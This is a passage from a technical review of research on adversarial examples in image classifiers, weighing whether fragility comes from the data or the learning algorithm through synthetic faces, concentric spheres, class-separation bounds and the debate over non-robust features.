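Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional neural network and two support vector machines (SVMs) on each of the 15 symmetric datasets. An SVM is trained to separate the classes with the widest possible margin. A linear SVM always has a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM can have a curved one because it scores an image by its similarity to stored training images, and that similarity falls off quickly with distance. The table gives the average change needed to flip each classifier's answer on five of the tasks.

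| Task | Best classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was 98% to 100% accurate on all 15 tasks but less robust than the best classifier on every one. On these three face tasks, changes about a quarter as large as those the best classifier could withstand were enough to fool the network. On the digits, the network withstood changes 60% to 70% as large as the best classifier could.

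The convolutional network also learned a non-robust boundary in a much simpler problem, where each class consisted of noisy copies of one face photograph. It did so even though the best boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two photographs.

The linear SVM was 100% accurate on all 15 tasks and the most fragile classifier in every row of the table. It computes a weighted sum of pixels that predicts the label perfectly but reverses under a change shorter than 1.5, which makes the sum a useful non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. This matters for the data view because even the symmetric datasets therefore contain fragile patterns that predict the label. As on the clustered data, though, these patterns can't by themselves explain the network's fragility, because an equally accurate and far more robust classifier exists.

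The RBF SVM serves as the practical learner required for the test. It learned from the same images as the network and was much more robust, and it was 100% accurate on all three digit tasks and on the male/female and eyeglasses tasks. It was less accurate than the network on the other face tasks, with 86% on brown hair, for instance, and averaged 95% over all 12 face tasks. The five tasks where it matched the network's accuracy are therefore the clearest evidence that a robust classifier could be learned from the training data.

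### More data, larger networks and adversarial training

The network's fragility does not seem to come from a shortage of examples, although robust learning can need more data than accurate learning. Richardson and Weiss could generate as many images as they wanted, and increasing the training set to one million did not noticeably improve robustness. Widening the first layer from 4 to 32 filters or increasing the depth to about 20 layers did not noticeably improve it either.

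These networks are small by current standards, and all of them were plain convolutional networks trained with Adam. The results make it unlikely that a modest increase in size or data would have helped, but they don't rule out an effect from a different kind of architecture or a much larger network.

Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes

$$\text{loss on clean images}+\beta\times\text{largest change in output within the radius}.$$

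Of the four values of β tested (0, 2, 5 and 10), only one produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than either the best classifier or the RBF SVM. The adversarial training method must be responsible for the lost accuracy, because the best classifier here is both accurate and robust. On photographs, the loss might instead be unavoidable for any robust classifier.

### Real faces and CIFAR-10

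Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on five real CelebA tasks. Again, the convolutional network and the linear SVM were fragile and the RBF SVM was more robust. The RBF SVM was nearly as accurate as the network on the bangs and heavy makeup tasks (93.7% against 94.0%, and 85.7% against 86.0%), but four to five points less accurate on the other three.

They also trained classifiers on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats against deer, and found the same order of robustness. The RBF SVM's clean accuracy was on average 7% below the network's, and the linear SVM's was 25% below the RBF SVM's.

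These runs are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones because nobody knows the best classifier for real images. The RBF SVM may have gained robustness by not using patterns that are fragile but useful, as a classifier does in the two-feature example of Ilyas and colleagues. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that different models may trade off accuracy and robustness differently on real data, and they searched only minimally for good SVM settings.

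### Weighing the synthetic experiment

The comparison depends on the strength of the attacks, which differed between classifiers. Richardson and Weiss used the strong Carlini–Wagner attack on the network and a simpler gradient attack on the best classifier and the SVMs. They repeated some of the simpler-attack experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack and got similar results.

This isn't a concern for the network, since a stronger attack could only make it look more fragile. Theory supports the best classifier's figures, but the RBF SVM's figures have no such independent check, and there is reason to doubt them. The attacker could change the images by any amount, so a working attack should always succeed. But on the bangs task, the SVM was 96% accurate before the attack and 18% after it. Even if the attack pushed all of the 4% of images the SVM had misclassified to the right answer, at least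 14% of the images resisted it. The SVM's gradient probably becomes too small to follow far from the stored images. The reported averages leave out failed attacks, so they may overstate the SVM's robustness.

The samples are blurry, but they keep most of the information about the classes. Networks trained on the symmetric face images and tested on real ones were on average only five points less accurate than networks trained on real images.

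The imposed symmetry is a larger limitation, because real photographs may well be asymmetric. On asymmetric data, even the best classifier failed under changes of 0.8 to 0.9 on the face tasks, and the network failed at about the same distance on symmetric data. If a network trained on real photographs fails at that distance, the cause might be the data or the learner. The experiment shows that the learner is enough to cause this much fragility on realistic images, but not how much of the fragility on real photographs it causes.

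### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, had earlier tested data with an even simpler rule. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so a correct classifier only has to compare an input's distance from the centre with a threshold between the two radii.

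Petersen and Zech point out that when the data leave gaps in the input space, the adversarial examples of an imperfect classifier can lie in the gaps or among the data. Gilmer and colleagues searched only among the data. Their attack kept the length of the input fixed, so the input stayed on its sphere and kept its true class.

In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

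To see how a network can be this accurate and still have errors nearby, Gilmer and colleagues studied one with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where *z* is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient α<sub>i</sub> lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. Suppose instead that half of the coefficients are 0.496 and the other half are 1.096, so that all 500 are wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere, the errors almost cancel. The sum averages 0.796, and the formula that Gilmer and colleagues give for the error rate puts a random point nearly nine standard deviations on the correct side, which is an error rate below one in 10<sup>18</sup>. An attacker only has to shift some of the point's length into the directions with the larger coefficients. A move of 0.37 along the sphere is enough, about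 a quarter of the typical distance between two points.

The trained networks behaved similarly. With unlimited training data, the squared network reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, most of its coefficients were wrong, although its estimated error rate was no more than about 10<sup>−11</sup>. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and the attack found errors again after 1,000 steps. This is strong evidence that the learning algorithm is at fault, because training moved the network away from a robust solution. The cause is the objective, which is to lower the average loss regardless of rare errors.

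The geometry of the data also contributes. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average, and an error rate of one in ten million puts it within 0.23. Three different architectures, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit. On the spheres, then, the only way to move errors further away is to make far fewer of them.

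The same learner can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. A nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate and robust on the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that it fails on the outer sphere even without an attack, because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. The paper's own method, which computes a robust feature from the data, gives an almost perfect classifier even under attack.

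The limit for spheres doesn't carry over to images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and whose average distance from an image was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, so its error rate allowed for much more robustness than it had.

### How far apart real classes lie

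On real images, researchers can still measure whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. Two images can be perturbed into the same image exactly when they are at most twice the perturbation radius apart, so a robust classifier needs a larger gap than that between classes.

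| Dataset | Usual radius | Gap needed | Smallest gap, training images | Smallest gap, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of images that were noisy, mislabelled or duplicated under two labels. After that, every gap between classes was larger than needed for a robust classifier to exist.

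Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change shorter than *r*. The argument is the same as for the sheets of Richardson and Weiss. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation radius. They concluded that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data. In theoretical examples where the two do conflict, such as the two Gaussian clouds of Ilyas and colleagues, the classes overlap.

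### The lowest error any classifier could have

The smallest gap shows only whether perfect robustness is possible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest possible error when it isn't. If two images of opposite classes are within twice the attacker's radius of each other, the attacker can change both into the same image, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. Any classifier therefore makes at least as many errors as the largest number of such pairs that share no images. With 2,000 images per class, 400 pairs with no shared images would mean at least 400 errors among 4,000 images, or 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this minimum.

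They applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using 2,000 training images per class. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, the classes were so far apart that the bound was not very informative, so they concentrated on changes limited by Euclidean distance. There, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum, and the difference grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Above a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training did not converge, although the classes were still far from indistinguishable. The bound was computed on the same images the networks were given, so the difference comes from the learner and not from a lack of data.

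Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes, where checking pairs of images isn't enough. For example, suppose there are three equally likely images, each from a different class. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible classes is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best classifier is right only a third of the time. Dai and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial training and the optimum was much larger with several classes than with two.

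These calculations treat a finite set of images as the whole distribution, but the true classes may overlap more than the samples do. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) reports that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) used the overlap between classes to estimate that certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof of robustness exists, can't exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023. If their estimate is right, certified methods are already close to their limit.

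Two results give reason to doubt that the overlap is so large. An ordinary network predicts the CIFAR-10 test labels with 99.50% accuracy, so the labels are almost entirely predictable, even for images people are unsure about. A limit set by class overlap should also apply to every classifier, certified or not, and the leading RobustBench model has 73.71% robust accuracy at radius 8/255. Unless the limit applies to a larger radius, either the attacks on that model miss many errors or the overlap estimate is too high.

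### Why separated images don't guarantee a learnable classifier

A classifier is robust on a set of images if it gives the right label near each of them, whatever it does elsewhere. An experiment that Yang and colleagues ran for another purpose illustrates this. They gave the images random labels and measured the gaps again. The smallest gap between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still twice the 0.062 needed. On MNIST it fell to 0.231, still above the 0.2 needed. By the same theorem, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, even though nobody could learn from them how to label a new image.

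The closest pairs of differently labeled images are farther apart with the real labels than with random ones, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that real classes are better separated. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was almost the same, at 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most images in a high-dimensional space are far apart whatever their labels, so a large gap is weak evidence that the classes form regions a learner could find.

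They noted that their measurements concern samples and don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. Still, they argued that close pairs of images from different classes are at least rare, since none appear in the test sets. That supports the existence of a robust classifier, but a learner also has to find the right regions between and beyond its training images.

Two of their experiments separate these problems. In the first, they trained networks on the test images. A CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images, so this architecture can represent a function that is robust around them. In the second, they trained the same architecture adversarially on the training images alone, and its robust accuracy was about 93% on those images but only 43.5% on the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training,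 to TRADES raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 43 to 26 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. Separation therefore shows that robustness is possible on the images in these datasets, but it leaves open whether a better algorithm could generalize robustly from the same training set or would need more examples.

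## Whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes

The best evidence that non-robustness comes from the data is the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained only on perturbed and apparently mislabelled images still learned to classify ordinary ones. This suggests that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the classes. If they all do, the data would explain why a network trained only for accuracy is fragile. If an attacker can also fool a network with perturbations that contain no such patterns, some of the fragility must come from somewhere else, most likely the learning algorithm.

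In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. Several commenters questioned what the relabelling experiment shows.

### Attacks that leave nothing to learn from

Nakkiran argued that some perturbations carry information about the classes while others only exploit the quirks of one network, and that the method of attack decides which kind one finds. An ordinary gradient attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. That change carries some information about planes. He wanted an attack that exploits only the network's quirks.

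He trained a ResNet-18, *f*, on CIFAR-10, and then ten more, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>10</sub>, on the same images from different random starting weights. For an image of class *y* and a target class *t*, his attack looks for the perturbed image *x*′ that minimizes

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term falls when *f* predicts the wrong class *t*, and the second falls when the other ten networks still predict the right class *y*. The attack therefore avoids changes that would push all the networks towards *t*.

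| Attack | Fools *f* | Fools a new network into the same class | New network trained on shifted labels: accuracy on true labels | Same network: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean radius 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean radius 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

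Nakkiran's attack fooled *f* almost as often as the ordinary attack, but a newly trained network rarely made the same mistakes. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network relied on the visible content of the images and learned almost nothing about the true classes.

Random targets rule out that alternative, so they make a cleaner test. In Crawford and colleagues' test, the network reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%. It had reached 62.0% with ordinary perturbations.

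At a radius of 8/255, almost every image has both kinds of adversarial example within reach, those that exploit fragile patterns in the data and those that exploit quirks of the network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but maintained that fixing the quirks isn't enough. They are right, but a network that stopped using the fragile patterns could still have quirks for an attacker to exploit.

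### Fragility that no pattern in the data explains

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no fragile patterns. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

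The network was still robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it later had to give different answers to nearly identical images, which made its output change steeply with the input. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the fragility doesn't appear without label noise or overfitting. Here it comes from both the labelling errors in the data and a training procedure that continues until the network reproduces them.

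Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, approached the question from the other side. They asked whether one can take a robust classifier and make it fragile without changing its performance on ordinary images. For a linear classifier with score *w* · *x*, this only takes tilting the boundary, as with the data on a horizontal line. If *u* · *x* = 0 for every natural image, replacing *w* by *w*′ = *w* + *ku* leaves all their scores unchanged, but the shortest change that reverses a score has length

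$$\frac{2\,|w\cdot x|}{\|w'\|},$$

which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. If *w* has length 1 and is at right angles to *u*, setting *k* to 100 makes the change about 100 times shorter.

Tanay and colleagues did this to a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, using the direction in which the training images vary least. As *k* increased from 0 to 100, its error rate stayed at 2.0%, but the perturbations needed to fool it kept getting smaller. They then altered the first layer of a four-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so that it responded strongly to 32 directions in which the images hardly vary. The network's accuracy remained 92.0%, but the median length of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

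These results show that an accurate network can be fragile in directions that carry almost no information about the classes. They don't show that training produces such networks, because Tanay and colleagues edited the weights by hand. The same paper also reports that tampering with 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images is enough to make state-of-the-art networks vulnerable to a chosen faint signal. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, but they learned from the tampered images to respond to the signal.

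The tilted classifier is an example of the loophole that Goh found in the definition of a useful non-robust feature, since the fragile part of its score is unrelated to the classes. Nakkiran generalized the objection by pointing out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. By this definition, every dataset has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them.

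The relabelling experiment rules out this possibility, because a network that learned to predict labels from *u* would fail on ordinary images. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed images did learn to classify ordinary images, and the remaining question is why.

### Leaks and copies

When the targets are random, one possible reason is that small perturbations leak robust features. Goh (2019) measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He trained a new linear classifier using only the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Because the scores are linear, he could calculate their robustness exactly. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target set and 6.81% when trained on the shifted-label set.

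Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the score Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. The leak could account for about a quarter of that network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. The share could be larger, since Goh tested only linear features. On the shifted-label set, 6.81% is worse than guessing, so the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set.

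In his other comment, Goh asked what such features look like. For a linear feature *a* · *x*, scaled to have variance 1, the usefulness that remains under an attack of radius ε is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y f(x)\,\right]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma},$$

where ‖*a*‖<sub>Σ</sub> is the standard deviation of *a* · *x* over the data and ‖*a*‖<sub>*</sub> is the most that a change of size 1 can shift it. A feature is fragile if the attacker can shift it a long way compared with how much it normally varies. Goh calculated both terms for the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the others and also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and fragile.

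Adding up many weak fragile features can produce a useful fragile one. If 100 otherwise unrelated patterns each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, their sum has a correlation of about 0.7. The averaging network on clustered data also gets a fragile classifier by adding many small contributions. Whether a network relies on such a sum depends partly on the learning algorithm.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. A new network trained on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, with those wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures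 of clothing, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained only on the clothing, with these labels, reached 91.04% accuracy on digits.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. If the first network tends to classify green pictures as frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network learns that green means frog. On this reading, the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation in which the first network's outputs are for perturbed images.

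Engstrom and colleagues answered that the distillation explanation restates their own hypothesis. Their result holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the second must be copying features, not weights. It could do well on new images only if those features predict the classes. They added that distillation alone can't explain why a new network learns nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations, since the labels on those images also match the first network's predictions.

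The answer works for photographs, but one of Wallace's smaller experiments suggests that copying doesn't depend on predictive patterns. He gave 32 random points in the plane random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions. The second network recovered the original labels of 23 of the 32 points. Random guessing would do at least as well only about once in a hundred tries. A single run on 32 points is weak evidence, but there is also a proof.

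### When a network can provably learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a two-layer network with two classes. Its neurons are leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fixed fraction of a negative input instead of zero. Gradient flow trains the first layer on *N* nearly orthogonal examples, and the second layer stays fixed. For this setting, Frei and co-workers had already proved that the trained network, despite its nonlinear neurons, has a flat decision boundary. It labels a new input *z* by the sign of *v* · *z*, where

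$$v=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k .$$

All the coefficients λ<sub>k</sub> are positive and lie within a limited range, so no training example has negligible weight.

The best attack on a flat boundary moves the input perpendicular to it, along the boundary's normal vector *v*. To push example *n* towards a target label *t*<sub>n</sub>, which is +1 or −1, the attacker adds ε*t*<sub>n</sub>*v*/‖*v*‖. Every perturbation is therefore the same vector, up to its sign. This vector is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, though it may look like noise.

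A second network then trains on the perturbed images with the target labels. Its boundary has the same form, with the new images and labels in place of the old ones. The sign of each perturbation is its target label, and training multiplies it by that label again, so all the perturbations add up instead of cancelling. The second network labels *z* by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\,t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{v\cdot z}{\|v\|},$$

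where the λ′<sub>n</sub> are its own coefficients. The part on the left comes from the visible content with its wrong labels. The part on the right has the same sign as the first network's score.

If the target labels are random, the contributions in the left part mostly cancel. For an input that resembles all the training images a little, the left part is at most on the order of *d*/*N*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *N* is the number of training examples, and the right part is on the order of *d*/√*N*. With 10,000 examples, the right part is about 100 times larger, ignoring constant factors, so the two networks agree. They can disagree on an input that closely resembles a few training images and is nearly unrelated to the rest.

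The proof for photographs assumes that, for the given input, the evidence from individual training images doesn't mostly cancel in *v* · *z*. The evidence adds up if the images contain predictive patterns, such as cats resembling other cats slightly more than they resemble dogs. If the original labels were random, the terms would have random signs, so their sum would typically be smaller by a factor of about √*N* and the right part would lose its advantage.

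Kumano and colleagues don't need this assumption when they add the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. The second network can then classify natural images well without having been trained on any. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) later assumed wide networks instead of orthogonal examples, and those results hold for any data distribution.

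These theorems are about agreement between two networks, which doesn't require predictive patterns in the original data. High accuracy on new images does require them, because the second network can learn only what the first one learned. So the relabelling experiment shows that perturbations encode the function the first network computes, and that this function predicts the classes. The first network's test accuracy had already shown that the function predicts the classes. The experiment doesn't show that the data forced the network to compute a fragile function.

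The vector *v* is nearly the same one that Vardi and co-workers used to flip the predictions of every ReLU network trained on nearly orthogonal points. Their theorem also covers random labels, so *v* always contains "class features" in the sense of this proof, even when the classes mean nothing.

The proof also leaves out the most important case, shifted labels. It explains learning from random targets, where Goh found a leak. With two classes, shifting the labels means flipping every one, so the visible content consistently works against the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues can handle this case only by also assuming that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is part of what the experiment was meant to establish.

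### Learning methods that don't use labels

If non-robust features are real properties of images, other ways of learning from images might be expected to pick them up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
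- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

They used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) twice, once with a standard network as the filter and once with a robust one. They trained a network on each rebuilt set with each method, then trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs to measure how well those outputs separated the classes. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

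On CIFAR-10, the robust-filter images kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, including ordinary supervised training, while the standard-filter images kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard-filter images kept 64.5% under supervised training but only 14.1% with a diffusion model, whereas the robust-filter images kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

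This is a stricter meaning of "useful" than the original, which only requires a feature to predict the label. A faint pattern can predict the label but help little with filling in patches or removing noise, because it makes up a tiny part of the pixel values. Poor results with self-supervised methods therefore don't refute the claim that the patterns predict the classes, but they do show that the patterns a network uses depend on its training task.

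Li and colleagues' transfer results support this. Attacks transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. If transfer came simply from patterns in the data, the training method should matter less. An attack that raised the contrastive loss had little effect on the classification loss, and vice versa.

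Li and colleagues also tested how robust networks become when trained on the robust-filter images. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, a supervised network kept 18.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with a weaker attack. But a contrastive network trained on the same images kept only 0.23% robust accuracy at 4/255 per pixel. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

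### Sorting attacks by whether other networks notice

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can find perturbations that exploit one network's quirks. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks find them. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different starting weights, and averaged their outputs. Their measure compares this average on the original image *x* and on the adversarial example *x*<sub>adv</sub>:

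$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

Here *f̃* is the average output, *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ), and ρ is the typical distance between unmodified images of the two classes. If cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart and an attack that turns a cat into a dog moves the average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as they would to a real change of class. When the score is near 0, their output barely changes, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

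To check the measure, they applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to two sets of adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

The table covers ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and includes only successful attacks. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that lowers the loss at the current weights and at the nearby weights where the loss is highest.

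| Training | Radius | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
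| Standard, on robust-filter images | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Standard, on robust-filter images | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

For the standard network, most of the successful attacks at the smallest radius are bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 are. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations and that gradient attacks tend to change predictive features when the radius is large enough.

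The shares describe only the adversarial examples the attack finds, not all those that exist. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the bugs found at the smaller radius still exist at the larger one, but the attack keeps lowering the loss for 100 steps and ends at a different perturbation. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255, so the 0.2% in the table greatly understates how many images have a bug within that radius.

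Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255, but the average per-pixel change needed to alter predictive features stayed at 0.013, the same as for standard training. With adversarial training it was 0.051. This change to the optimizer therefore protects against bugs without making the network use more robust features.

Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to explain why networks trained on robust-filter images are much less robust than the adversarially trained network that served as the filter. Li and colleagues had suggested that robust features alone aren't enough to make a network robust. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the networks trained on these images scored below 0.10. Mostly low scores would have pointed to bugs, so most attacks were changing predictive features. Crawford and colleagues then used one of these networks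 as the filter for a further set of images. The new images looked like those rebuilt with a standard network, not like the robust-filter images the network had trained on.

They conclude that robust features contain non-robust ones, and that a dataset alone can't determine which features a network learns, because this also depends on how the network processes the input. On this account, features explain the gap in robustness, as the data view holds, but the learner partly determines which features are learned.

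The measure counts a perturbation as using "data features" if it fools networks trained from other starting weights. Those networks share an architecture, an optimizer and a loss as well as the data, so a high score could reflect either the data or a bias common to all the networks. The vector of Vardi and co-workers, for example, would get a high score even on random labels. A low score is still good evidence that the perturbation relies on a quirk of one network.

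### Whether features matter more than bugs

There is a reasonable argument that fragile but predictive features are the main cause of adversarial examples. Perturbations from ordinary attacks transfer between networks, and other networks can learn from them. Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to find perturbations without these properties. The leak that Goh measured is too small to explain the relabelling results. Even the link between superposition and fragility might arise because a network that represents more features gives an attacker more to exploit. If this argument is right, standard networks are accurate partly because they use fragile features, and making them robust will reduce their accuracy.

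Crawford and colleagues' measurements weaken the claim that bugs appear only when someone looks for them. Their attack had no extra term to look for bugs, yet bugs made up 39.6% of its successes at 3/255, a radius that left the standard network with only 3.7% robust accuracy. Bugs are therefore common near the smallest radius that defeats a standard network. The claim holds better at 8/255, the usual radius for comparing defences.

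The ease with which an attack finds a feature doesn't explain why the network relies on it. Results from Kumano and colleagues suggest that whenever networks trained on the same data learn similar functions, perturbations will transfer between them and can be used to train other networks, whether or not a robust alternative exists. Li and colleagues found that the choice of training method affects transfer more than the choice of architecture, which also points to the learning algorithm as a source of non-robustness.

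Useful fragile features don't imply that robustness must reduce accuracy. Richardson and Weiss's symmetric face images contain such features, yet the best classifier for those images is both accurate and robust.

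## Changing the optimizer or the architecture while the data stay fixed

If the learner causes much of the fragility, a different learner should produce a much more robust network from the same images. In CIFAR-10 measurements by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% and lowered clean accuracy by about six points. Changing the optimizer or the architecture while still training on unmodified images has a real but much smaller effect, and its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

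### SGD against adaptive optimizers

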